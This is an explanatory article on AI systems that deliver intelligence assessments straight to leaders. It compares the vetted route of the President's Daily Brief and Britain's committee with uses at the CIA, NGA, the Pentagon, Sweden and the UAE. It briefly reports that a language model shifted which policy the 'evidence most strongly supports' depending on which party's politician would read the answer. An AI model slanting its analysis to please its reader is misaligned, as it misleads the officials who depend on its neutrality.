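# AI Systems That Report Directly to Decision-Makers: Independent Analysis and Its Safeguards

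## How does analysis normally reach a leader?

Governments employ analysts to turn raw information, such as an agent's message, an intercepted call or a satellite photograph, into assessments, which are judgements about what is happening or will happen. The reader is often a decision-maker, meaning a person with authority to commit a state to action, such as a head of government, a minister or a military commander. Before an assessment reaches that reader, other people vet it by checking the analyst's sources, editing the text, comparing it with the views of other agencies and recording who disagrees.

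Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a competent page on a foreign crisis within minutes. Their assessments may reach a decision-maker without some or all of the usual vetting. Any such route is a direct channel, whether the leader asks the system or an aide passes on its answer. The easiest way to see what a direct channel leaves out is to look at the ordinary route, which is unusually well documented in the United States.

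### The President's Daily Brief

The President's Daily Brief is a daily summary of intelligence and analysis for the president and a few senior officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, assembles and delivers it using contributions from the CIA and others, according to the official explainer *What is the PDB?*. Its modern form dates to 1961, when John F. Kennedy's staff, overwhelmed by overlapping intelligence publications, asked for a single digest small enough to fit in the president's breast pocket. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), a study written for the CIA about the brief under three presidents, describes hour by hour how the agency produced it around 1995.

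Suppose that an agent inside a foreign defence ministry tells his handler that the army will mobilise next week. His message would go through the same steps as a real one.

Intelligence services first check the source, for example whether an agent saw an order himself or heard about it from a friend. *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) describes how Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) does this. Its reports have to separate first-hand fact from hearsay and from the agent's own opinion. SIS traditionally had "Requirements" officers, who did not run agents, do the checking, because a handler grows loyal to his agent and begins to overrate him. One Soviet source photographed thousands of documents for SIS and the CIA and also gave them his political opinions. His hostility to the regime coloured those opinions so heavily that the two agencies circulated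 them under a different code name from the documents.

This check should stop rumour, wishful thinking and fabrication from passing as knowledge. It takes experienced people who produce no intelligence of their own, so services are tempted to save money by cutting them. SIS absorbed its Requirements side into operations in stages from 1979, and the weakened check contributed to Britain's misjudgement of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Secrecy can also let errors through, because a service protects an agent by showing his reports to few people, who may not include the specialist who could spot the flaw. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) records that, after this happened over Iraq, British agencies agreed a procedure for circulating sensitive reports more widely.

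An analyst then compares the message with all the other relevant evidence, such as intercepts, photographs of barracks, embassy cables and the local press. A true report can still mislead, perhaps because this army calls up reservists every autumn, and somebody should notice that during drafting. The brief's staff met early in the morning, a full day before delivery, and chose topics by weighing what readers had asked about, what new secret material had come in and what the newspapers were likely to make urgent. The result leans towards exotic sources and is often mocked as "CNN plus secrets". Most of the evidence is left out of the finished piece. Drawing on 15 years as a CIA analyst, Root writes in *What I Learned Writing for the President’s Daily Brief* that a piece is usually one page long, with the event, its cause and the outlook all in the first sentence.

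By eight in the evening a draft was ready for the head of the CIA's analysts and for the director, who could receive it at home by secure fax. Editing continued through the night, printing began in the early hours, and briefers delivered the copies by hand between six and nine in the morning. Editors catch loose wording, claims that go beyond the evidence, and small errors that make readers doubt the rest. But their changes can also leave the person responsible for a text unfamiliar with its final wording. William Webster, who directed the CIA under George H. W. Bush, read the draft before going to bed, knowing that it would change until four in the morning, and caught up on the changes during the drive to the White House.

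Other agencies with a stake in the subject also comment on the piece. Root describes many rounds of review, after which it counts as the judgement of the whole intelligence community. This coordination guards against any one agency's blind spots. For example, diplomats may know that the defence minister likes to bluff before a negotiation, while military analysts may know that no fuel has moved. But coordination also makes the analysis less blunt. Several senior officials in Treverton's study preferred the *Morning Summary*, a rival digest that a small State Department office produced far more cheaply until 2001, because they found it edgier and more provocative. Their preference is not evidence that it was right more often.

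The text should show where the agencies still disagree, and Root advises analysts to leave room for this. Recording dissent keeps the reader from thinking that the agencies all agree. But on a single page, each line of dissent takes the place of a line of evidence, and a leader who wants a particular answer may find it in the minority view.

The last step is a conversation. The writers prepare the briefers that morning, and the briefers then sit with the president or cabinet member, answer questions and take away the ones they cannot answer. Treverton found that officials in all three administrations valued the briefers at least as much as the document. A briefer can correct a misreading on the spot, and a sceptical reader can test the analysis. The elder Bush, himself a former CIA director, once bet his briefer an ice cream that the agency was wrong to expect Daniel Ortega to win Nicaragua's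 election, and he collected it when Ortega lost. On a Saturday in August 1991, the last item in the brief warned of a likely coup attempt in the Soviet Union. The text alone did not settle how much weight the warning deserved, so Bush asked Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, whether to take it seriously. Gates said yes and explained why.

The briefing takes half an hour of a president's day. It has also raised a concern that is older than chatbots, about leaving a leader alone with a persuasive source of analysis. Under George W. Bush, sessions with intelligence officers turned into discussions of policy. American intelligence agencies do not recommend policy, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, complained that the president was having those discussions without his cabinet. The White House eventually scheduled the longer sessions and invited the cabinet members concerned.

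The process is expensive, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has criticised the money, staff time and technology that go into one product. It is also easily disrupted. Bill Clinton stopped taking the oral briefing for a time and read the document alone. In May 2025 the then director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, began moving the brief's staff from the CIA to ODNI buildings, PBS reported in *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*. The National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views into joint assessments, moved with them. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cites unnamed officials who said the CIA has stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council, so decision-makers receive fewer joint reports on subjects including Iran. *Secret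 Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Jay Clayton, director since August 2026, wants ODNI to go back to coordinating. American leaders therefore do not always get the fully coordinated brief with which an AI system might be compared.

### The British committee

Britain sends its national assessments through the Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior officials from across government review and endorse them. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which serves the Committee, usually writes the drafts. Groups of working-level experts from the departments and agencies challenge each draft before it reaches the Committee. The Iraq Inquiry, the public inquiry into Britain's part in the 2003 war, called these Current Intelligence Groups. The Committee's chairman has direct access to the Prime Minister but speaks for the Committee and has no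 separate standing.

This process aims to produce one agreed text, and Davies notes that the long-recognised danger of such a collegial method is groupthink. After Iraq, the UK Government tried to counter this by giving a standing team the job of challenging drafts and adding a box to each assessment stating how much intelligence it was based on. If the Committee cannot reach consensus, the chairman notes the dissent on the face of the paper.

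### Directive 203 and its probability words

Reviewers need a common standard for judging assessments. American intelligence agencies use Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources. It also requires analysis to meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which cover the handling of sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, relevance, argument, changes of view, accuracy and visual material.

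Under the tradecraft standards, the analyst writing up the mobilisation report would have to tell the reader that the claim rests on one agent who heard it second-hand. The analyst would also have to separate that information from any assumptions, such as that the ministry is not deceiving the agent. The analyst should weigh other explanations, such as an exercise, and name the signs that would change the judgement. If last week's brief called mobilisation improbable, the analyst must explain the change in this week's. Brent Scowcroft, the elder Bush's national security adviser, had seen why such a rule matters, because the team that wrote the yearly estimate of the Soviet Union was tempted to make the previous year's look prescient. Under the accuracy standard, analysts should also not avoid hard judgements to lower their risk of being wrong.

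Agencies must evaluate their own products against these standards. Analysts can take complaints about bias or politicisation to an ombuds at ODNI, a senior official who holds no other post there. Politicisation means bending an assessment towards what a leader or agency wants to hear.

The best-known part of the directive matches terms for likelihood to probability ranges. Analysts must choose from two sets of terms, and if they mix the sets, they must add a note that the terms mean the same. Britain has a similar scale, set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office responsible for British analysts' standards.

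| US range | US terms (either set) | Nearest British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
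| 55–80% | likely; probable | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The American and British scales differ slightly. A 40% chance of mobilisation is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and a minister might well take these as different messages. Both governments prefer words to bare figures. PHIA's reason is that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so "55%" would look more precise than it is.

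Confidence describes how well supported a judgement is, which is separate from how likely the event is, so an analyst can think mobilisation likely on thin evidence. Directive 203 forbids stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that mobilisation is likely". British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis and the volatility of the subject. Under the common standards of PHIA (2025), they must also keep a fully referenced copy of each product for audit, which preserves provenance, the record of where each claim came from.

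### How a language model writes an assessment

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Developers adjust its internal numbers on a huge body of text until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Further training then favours answers that people or automatic graders score highly. Given a question about the mobilisation, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many current systems produce long working before the answer. On its own, a model has only what it retained from training, which stops at some date, so developers connect it to documents and databases. Either software finds passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input, or the model runs its own searches, using the results to search again. The same process produces both true and false sentences. An invented troop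 figure can be as probable a continuation as the real one and read just as smoothly, and graders who give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. Retrieved documents reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because the search may miss the crucial report, the report may have been planted, or the summary may go further than its source.

An AI system can easily imitate the form of Directive 203, because anyone can instruct a model to write "likely" or "moderate confidence" in the right places. But its calibration, meaning whether its 80% claims come true about 80% of the time, has to be tested.

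### Four degrees of direct channel

AI can enter the route from raw report to leader at several points, and the amount of vetting that survives depends on where.

1. A model helps an analyst. It translates the intercepts, searches the files or argues against the draft, while the analyst writes the page and every later review takes place. Strictly, no direct channel exists yet, though a model's mistake can slip in at the start, where reviewers may not think to look for it.
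2. A model drafts and a person signs. An analyst or aide reads the machine's page on the mobilisation and sends it up under his or her own name. If source checks and coordination follow, the page is an ordinary assessment with an unusual author. If the signature is the only check, the channel is direct.
3. A leader questions the model. The minister types "Will they mobilise?" and reads the reply, with no source officer, editor or second agency in between. Follow-up questions give the exchange the feel of an oral briefing, but there may be no colleague in the room to say how seriously to take the answer.
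4. A model alerts the leader unasked. It monitors incoming reports and sends a warning at three in the morning. The system now settles what the leader hears about and when, a choice that the brief's staff used to make at their morning meeting, and the warning may arrive before any analyst has seen the report behind it.

The degrees measure how much human review stands between the model and the leader, regardless of the model's quality. Leaders can find it hard to tell them apart. If an aide pastes together a memo from a chatbot's answers, the president who reads it is at the second degree but may believe the memo came through the ordinary route.

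## How do AI assessments reach decision-makers today?

AI assessments mostly reach decision-makers through people. Analysts and staff officers use language models to search, summarise and draft, and their superiors read the result as ordinary paperwork. There is little public evidence of more direct reporting. One American agency sends out intelligence products made without human involvement, and its former director wanted the president to know which products these were. A few political leaders have said that they consult chatbots, and the United Arab Emirates has announced an advisory seat in its cabinet for an AI system. None of these cases shows a head of government receiving an unreviewed AI assessment of a foreign crisis and acting on it. Such cases may still exist, because governments keep most of what their leaders read secret.

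### Products untouched by human hands

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery and maps for the American government and armed forces. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that some of its products now carried the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label shows whether software analysed the image or handled the distribution, and software also writes the label. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions.

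In form, this is close to the fourth degree, in which a system reports to a leader unasked. The content may fall short of an assessment, however. A count of trucks outside a barracks, for example, is closer to raw information, because somebody still has to judge whether the army is about to mobilise. NGA would not release the label's full text or an image of it, so outsiders cannot tell how much judgement the products contain. Whitworth also said that a person might need to double-check the model in targeting, navigation safety and warning, and a report of mobilisation would count as a warning. His remarks imply that labelled products reach the top of government, but they do not establish that a president has relied on one. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that his successor promised in May 2026 to publish a blueprint for making NGA an "AI first organization", in line with the Pentagon's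 AI strategy.

The CIA's best-known experiment is harder to classify. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in Washington that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) dates this to 2025. A Politico article reposted by Simple News Channel (2026) calls it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, but ends by saying only that the report "may be" the first of its kind. All three outlets paraphrase Ellis on this point, so his exact claim is uncertain.

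They also don't identify the report's subject, the model used or the readers. An editor may have checked the text before it went out, which would make it an example of the second degree, a machine's draft approved by a person. It may instead have gone straight to a customer, or been a trial that was never sent outside the agency. The episode confirms little more than that the CIA can produce such a report and was willing to announce it.

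Ellis expects every CIA analytic platform to include AI "co-workers", a classified version of the commercial tools, within a couple of years. They would draft key judgements, edit for clarity, test conclusions, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, and flag trends for analysts to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said, and he promised that people would make the key decisions.

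This formally counts as the first degree, in which a model helps an analyst who remains responsible for the text. But the key judgements are the few sentences at the top of an assessment that a busy reader is most likely to read. If an analyst accepts the model's version of them with light edits, the work has moved from the first degree to the second without anyone deciding that it should. Later reviewers would still see the text, if the agency keeps those reviewers. Ellis also forecasts that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

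### OSIRIS and its users

The CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which gathers public and commercially available information, built a tool called OSIRIS that writes annotated summaries of this material and has a chatbot that answers follow-up questions. Thousands of analysts across the intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). It runs on unclassified data, so an analyst working on the mobilisation could ask it about local press reports of troop trains but could not expect it to have information about the agent in the ministry.

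A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes the bolder claim that OSIRIS has "proved" that such platforms are beginning to let policymakers explore intelligence for themselves. In its hypothetical example, an ambassador or regional commander questions a constantly updated threat picture half an hour before meeting a foreign counterpart. That would be the third degree, in which a leader questions the model.

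The record does not support this. While the CIA was preparing the tool, *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China* (Martin and Manson, 2023) reported that it would not be available to policymakers. Jennifer Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital innovation directorate until early 2024, wrote in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) that OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products" and helps "the specialist user" make sense of large volumes of material. The opinion piece itself elsewhere describes the chatbot as support for analysts and names no policymaker who has used it.

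Access may have widened since 2024, and the CIA may have similar systems that are less visible than OSIRIS. When Fortune (2024) asked whether OSIRIS was the CIA's only large-scale use of a language model, the agency's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, replied that it was the only one the agency had disclosed. Based on public information, though, OSIRIS belongs at the first degree.

### Chatbots and alerts in the US defence department

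In December 2025, the US defence department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal started with Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

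James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. He said 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total since the platform began. One of the two numbers must be out of date or count something else. Either way, more than half the department has tried GenAI.mil.

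Most of this use is unrelated to intelligence. The department launched its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. But planning and policy papers go to senior officials. A staff officer who puts two paragraphs from Gemini about a neighbouring country's intentions into a memo for a general has opened a channel of the second degree. Officials have also boasted of using the platform to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). It is unclear how many such drafts contain judgements about foreign states, and user counts don't show this.

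Mazol said the department would put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which restrict material even further. An aide could then ask a chatbot about the mobilisation on a network that also held the agent's report. In September this was still a plan, and the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, warned at the same conference that the department was short of computing capacity.

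Commanders already receive something like machine alerts when they choose targets. Several people familiar with the operations told CNN that during the 2026 Iran war, AI tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted satellite data, intercepts and other material and flagged potential targets. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN) also describes the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that moves possible targets into a queue for military leaders to consider. General Michael Kurilla, who formerly led US forces in the Middle East, said his command had built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets a day.

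This resembles the fourth degree because software helps determine what a commander looks at first. The software assesses only what stands at a given place and whether it might be a target. Staff and military lawyers also advise the commander, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Senate that "humans make decisions". At a thousand targets a day, however, one person making every decision would have less than a minute and a half for each. Commanders delegate, but this pace suggests that they must still take much of what the system reports on trust.

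### Leaders who ask for themselves

The clearest example of a head of government questioning a model is Ulf Kristersson. In August 2025, as Sweden's prime minister, he told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat to brainstorm and get a "second opinion", as Min (2025) reported. The remark caused a backlash in Sweden. His spokesperson replied that he did not use sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. This is confirmed use at the third degree, on general questions of running a country and alongside the usual advice from officials. Nothing in the accounts suggests that he asked about a military threat.

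For its 2026 study *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, which mainly covers Germany, Switzerland and Britain, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch tried to find out what other ministers ask chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spent one to two hours a day with chatbots, especially Claude. He described giving the model loose thoughts, asking it for structure and two or three more ideas, reflecting, and repeating the process four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry answered that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. If both statements are true, a large part of a minister's daily thinking counts as private and leaves no official record.

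Britain disclosed slightly more. *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts that Peter Kyle had typed into ChatGPT as technology secretary. They were mild, and he asked which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government then refused broader requests as "vexatious", so it is unclear whether the seven are typical.

AlgorithmWatch also recalls the allegation that the Trump administration used a chatbot to calculate the tariffs it announced in April 2025. Observers traced the odd tariff figures to a simple formula, and several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. The group says the link cannot be proven. Officials could have reached such a crude calculation without help, and the chatbots could have learned it from the same writings on trade that officials had read.

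AlgorithmWatch ran its own small experiment, which is more relevant to aides than to leaders. It sent language models requests like those officials might write and varied details such as which politician would read the answer. In one case, replacing a politician from Germany's centre-left SPD with one from the centre-right CDU, or the reverse, changed which policy the model identified as the one the "evidence most strongly supports", even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Many other substitutions had no such effect, so the test cannot show how common the problem is. But some government training advises officials to tell the chatbot whom they are briefing. An aide who follows that advice could get an answer slanted towards the minister's politics, and the minister would see a memo that looks neutral.

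The most formal arrangement is in the United Arab Emirates. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of federal bodies and state companies. The Dubai Media Office says the system's tasks are to support decisions and analyse them in real time. The system works at the fourth degree if it comments while ministers talk, or at the third if it responds only to their questions.

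Official sources now describe the system as in place. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it as an advisory member on "all federal, ministerial, and government company boards", and *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, from the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, reports that it has been deployed across federal boards since January. An earlier item in the newsletter mentions successful trials with the cabinet. None of these accounts describes a cabinet meeting in which the system took part, a question a minister asked it or a decision it changed. The appointment is therefore well documented, but the system's use in cabinet is still only an official claim.

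Drawing partly on FBI reports, Ewbank writes that China uses AI to harvest personal data and to combine the results of hacking with other sources into a fuller intelligence picture. She does not describe how that picture reaches Chinese leaders, so we cannot place China on the scale.

### Why the route is getting shorter

Leaders rely on intelligence services because they cannot do the work themselves. In *AI and expertise*, a 2026 essay for the CIA's in-house journal, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin divides the work that decision-makers delegate into sensing (collecting information) and sense-making (working out what it means). A president still cannot recruit an agent in a foreign ministry, but with a chatbot he can do some of the sense-making himself, or feel that he has.

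The Cipher Brief piece notes that a model can suggest possible connections to an analyst in seconds, but the analyst may then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate and for superiors to approve. Once drafting takes almost no time, vetting accounts for nearly all of the delay, which makes it tempting to cut. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said the agency cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, another essay in the CIA's journal, the former senior analyst William Schlickenmaier adds that customers are a source of pressure and warns that without radical change the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

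Agencies also have more material than people can read. Whitworth said NGA held more data than any other intelligence agency and needed help with it. Demand has grown as well. NGA's *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) reports that the rate of its key publications rose nearly eightfold over three years and that they had growing success with cabinet-level readers. An agency that publishes eight times as much must employ far more reviewers, review each item less, or release some items unreviewed, as NGA does with its machine-made products.

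Staff cuts also create pressure to adopt AI, although the evidence that they have caused anyone to do so is weak. In June 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump's plan to tear down ODNI* reported a plan to dismantle ODNI. Fewer coordinators would mean fewer checks on every draft, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Whitworth presented AI as help for his staff and said the agency was "not fearful" about whether it would replace people's jobs.

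Distrust may matter more to the leaders themselves. In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA products from the past decade for failing to be independent of political considerations. According to the CIA (2026), a presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds, and an internal review agreed. Ellis, who would announce the AI-written report seven weeks later, led that review. Critics see the danger of politicisation as coming from the leaders instead. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and the withdrawal of security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to keep quiet.

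Leaders will suspect the analysts of bias if they accept the first account, or of fear if they accept the second. Either suspicion gives them a reason to look for an assessment from outside the agencies, and a chatbot is the cheapest source of one. No leader has publicly given this reason for using a chatbot. Kristersson came closest, but he said only that he wanted a second opinion.

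## What can a leader gain from independent AI analysis?

A second opinion of the kind Kristersson wanted is most useful when it is independent, meaning its errors have different causes from those of the institution it checks. Two independent sources will seldom make the same mistake, so a leader who hears both may notice when one is wrong. AI systems can also answer faster than an agency and on more subjects. These advantages are fairly easy to obtain, but independence is harder because a system may work from the agencies' own reports, and its builders, the leader's staff and foreign adversaries can all distort its answers.

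### What happens to an assessment on the way up

In March 2005 Curlee, then a junior analyst in Baghdad, had a graph on her laptop showing that attacks were rising. A general was due to speak to the president within the hour, so he ordered her out of her seat, deleted the graph and told her to print what was left, which she did.

In principle, a direct channel prevents this. The general had an interest in showing progress, and the analyst kept quiet rather than argue with him. Software that sent the attack figures straight to the White House would have shown that attacks were rising, unless the general's staff had set it up.

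Whole commands can also distort their reports. In 1967 General William Westmoreland reduced the estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam to show progress, over the objections of CIA analyst Samuel Adams. The scale of the Tet Offensive some months later showed that the estimates were too low. A language model has no campaign to defend, so it lacks an army's reason to undercount the enemy.

Uncertainty can also be lost unintentionally. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of mobilisation next week at 60%, but the finished text says only "likely". An aide with two minutes to brief the minister then says that the agencies expect mobilisation. Each summary is fair, but the minister no longer knows that the analyst saw a 40% chance of no mobilisation. A minister who questioned a model directly could ask for the figure and the evidence behind it. Leaders can use such figures. The Cipher Brief's *A Former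 Presidential Briefer Rethinks Truth to Power* reports that Barack Obama approved the raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected hideout after debating what he called "a 50/50 proposition". That uncertainty reached him through the ordinary channel, so a hierarchy doesn't always lose it.

Agencies that must agree on a text also tend to settle on wording that none of them objects to. In Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), two professors at the US Army's staff college, Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, propose an AI "Chief Skeptic" whose job is to disagree. It would use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. The user lists several explanations, compares every piece of evidence with each of them, and looks for the one that best fits all the evidence. The system would also reject phrases such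 as "we feel strongly" and require a probability instead. A committee can follow the same method, but its members may hold back criticism because they have to keep working together.

The two professors think such a system would have "systematically dismantled" the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, by making officials consider that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. This is too confident, because the evidence included fabricated reports from a source known as Curveball. A model comparing the hypotheses would have treated his reports as evidence that Saddam was not bluffing until somebody checked the source.

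A simpler benefit is that AI can cover more countries. An agency has to decide which countries get an analyst, and a small one may get little attention until it has a coup. Asking a model about it costs almost nothing. The foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report from CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, predicts that AI will give analysts quick access to a much wider range of data. In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) go further and imagine "CIA analysts in a data-center". They expect models to combine satellite images, phone-location traces, social media and written documents in one system that an official can question. However, neglected countries also tend to leave fewer documents, and a model can write just as fluently when it has few to draw on.

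A model can also answer follow-up questions within seconds, even when a briefer would have to go away and ask. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that between finished reports, an analyst's current judgement has existed only in the analyst's head. A model could update a written estimate whenever new material arrived. Forethought's *Design sketches* describes a future in which anybody can query a system as they would a search engine and get a forecast as good as a top human forecaster's. It adds that such tools could help unsavoury actors as much as everyone else, or more.

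Researchers have begun to measure some of these gains with uplift studies, which test how much better people work with an AI tool than without it. Kruus and colleagues ran what they call a preliminary study on automating strategic intelligence. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of their 30 participants a proprietary AI tool for an analysis task and gave the others none. With so few participants, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance. Forecasting research offers firmer evidence that a model can help. In *AI-augmented predictions*, people with a strong AI assistant predicted 24% to 28% more accurately than a control group whose weaker model gave no specific forecasting advice.

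Uplift of this kind is evidence for giving models to analysts. A president using the same tool alone has less time than an analyst, usually knows less about the subject, and may miss an error the analyst would catch. An analyst with a model can also cover more countries and answer in minutes. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, favoured giving models to analysts at the *AI+Intelligence Summit* held by SCSP, an American technology think tank. He wanted analysts to experiment widely without exposing policymakers to unrefined output.

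Frankness is the only benefit that requires a leader to bypass the institution, so the case for a direct channel depends on how badly the institution distorts the information it gives the leader.

### The American disputes of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration and its critics accuse each other of politicising intelligence, and two disputes show what each side can point to.

In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee, who was then on the National Security Council staff, sent the request. A yes would have helped the administration invoke the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law last used in the Second World War. In February the Council answered that Venezuela's government was unlikely to have directed the gang.

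According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, Gabbard's chief of staff then told the Council to revise its text so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. A new version in April softened the language but kept the judgement. The government released that version in May, and within days Gabbard fired the Council's acting chair and his deputy.

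Gabbard's side describes the same events as a clean-up. She said the leak of the February memo politicised intelligence, and her deputy chief of staff said the two officials were "Biden holdovers" who had been "politicizing intelligence". Ratcliffe told the cabinet that he was restructuring the CIA to remove politicisation by "bad actors in the past".

The administration has a better argument in an older case. Ratcliffe's CIA reviewed the agencies' assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. The review found a compressed timetable and excessive secrecy among those working on the assessment. It also criticised the decision to overrule senior analysts and include the Steele dossier, a private collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. Curlee accepts that these were real problems, but replies that the bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee scrutinised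 the assessment and upheld it.

The evidence on Tren de Aragua favours the critics. Just Security cites internal emails that give a political reason for the revision, but it can report only an assertion to support the charge against the two officials. Its author and Curlee are both former CIA officers who oppose the administration's actions, but the emails matter regardless of their politics. The 2016 review shows that agencies can also cut corners without pressure from the president they serve, so a leader of either party could reasonably want an outside check.

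It is less clear what an AI system would have added, because the Council's unwelcome answer on Venezuela did reach the White House. Any damage from the firings is more likely to appear in later assessments, which frightened analysts may soften without being asked. A model has no clearance or pension to lose, so the firings give it no reason to soften its next answer.

The war with Iran suggests a limit to this benefit. Curlee blames the silence of intimidated officers and writes of crises "that no one was willing to forecast". *Missing Intelligence*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes officials who did forecast them. Before the strikes, the CIA reportedly judged that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard could replace the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, if he was killed. American officials thought Israeli plans to topple the regime were "detached from reality",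 and Ratcliffe reportedly called the options for regime change "farcical". In RUSI's view, the president followed his gut instinct instead.

Much of this comes from leaks by officials who had a reason to make themselves look wise. If it is right, though, the White House had enough analysis and paid too little attention to it, and the same warning from a model might also have been ignored. But Fiona Hill, a former Trump adviser, has said that he distrusts anyone who is not personally loyal to him, and a president who suspects the agencies may listen to a machine he thinks of as his own. He would then believe it because it was his, whether or not it was right.

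People outside government could also supply a second opinion. Just Security proposes that former analysts, academics and specialists in open sources write unclassified "shadow assessments", perhaps through a foundation-funded consortium. These outsiders would not have access to secret reports, but the director of national intelligence could not fire them.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

The value of a second opinion depends on how closely its errors follow those of the first. Suppose the agencies and an AI system each estimate what percentage of the foreign army's brigades is ready to move. Both sources are unbiased, meaning that over many such questions their estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. Both have the same typical error, σ (sigma), measured as a standard deviation. The correlation between their errors, ρ (rho), is 0 if one source's error gives no clue to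 the other's and 1 if the two always make the same error.

The leader takes the average of the two estimates. Its variance, which is the square of its typical error, is:

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

The gap between the two estimates has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). The results below assume that each source is typically wrong by 20 percentage points.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Typical error of the average | Typical gap between the two estimates |
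|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 points | 28.3 points |
| 0.5 | 17.3 points | 20.0 points |
| 0.8 | 19.0 points | 12.6 points |
| 1 | 20.0 points | 0 points |

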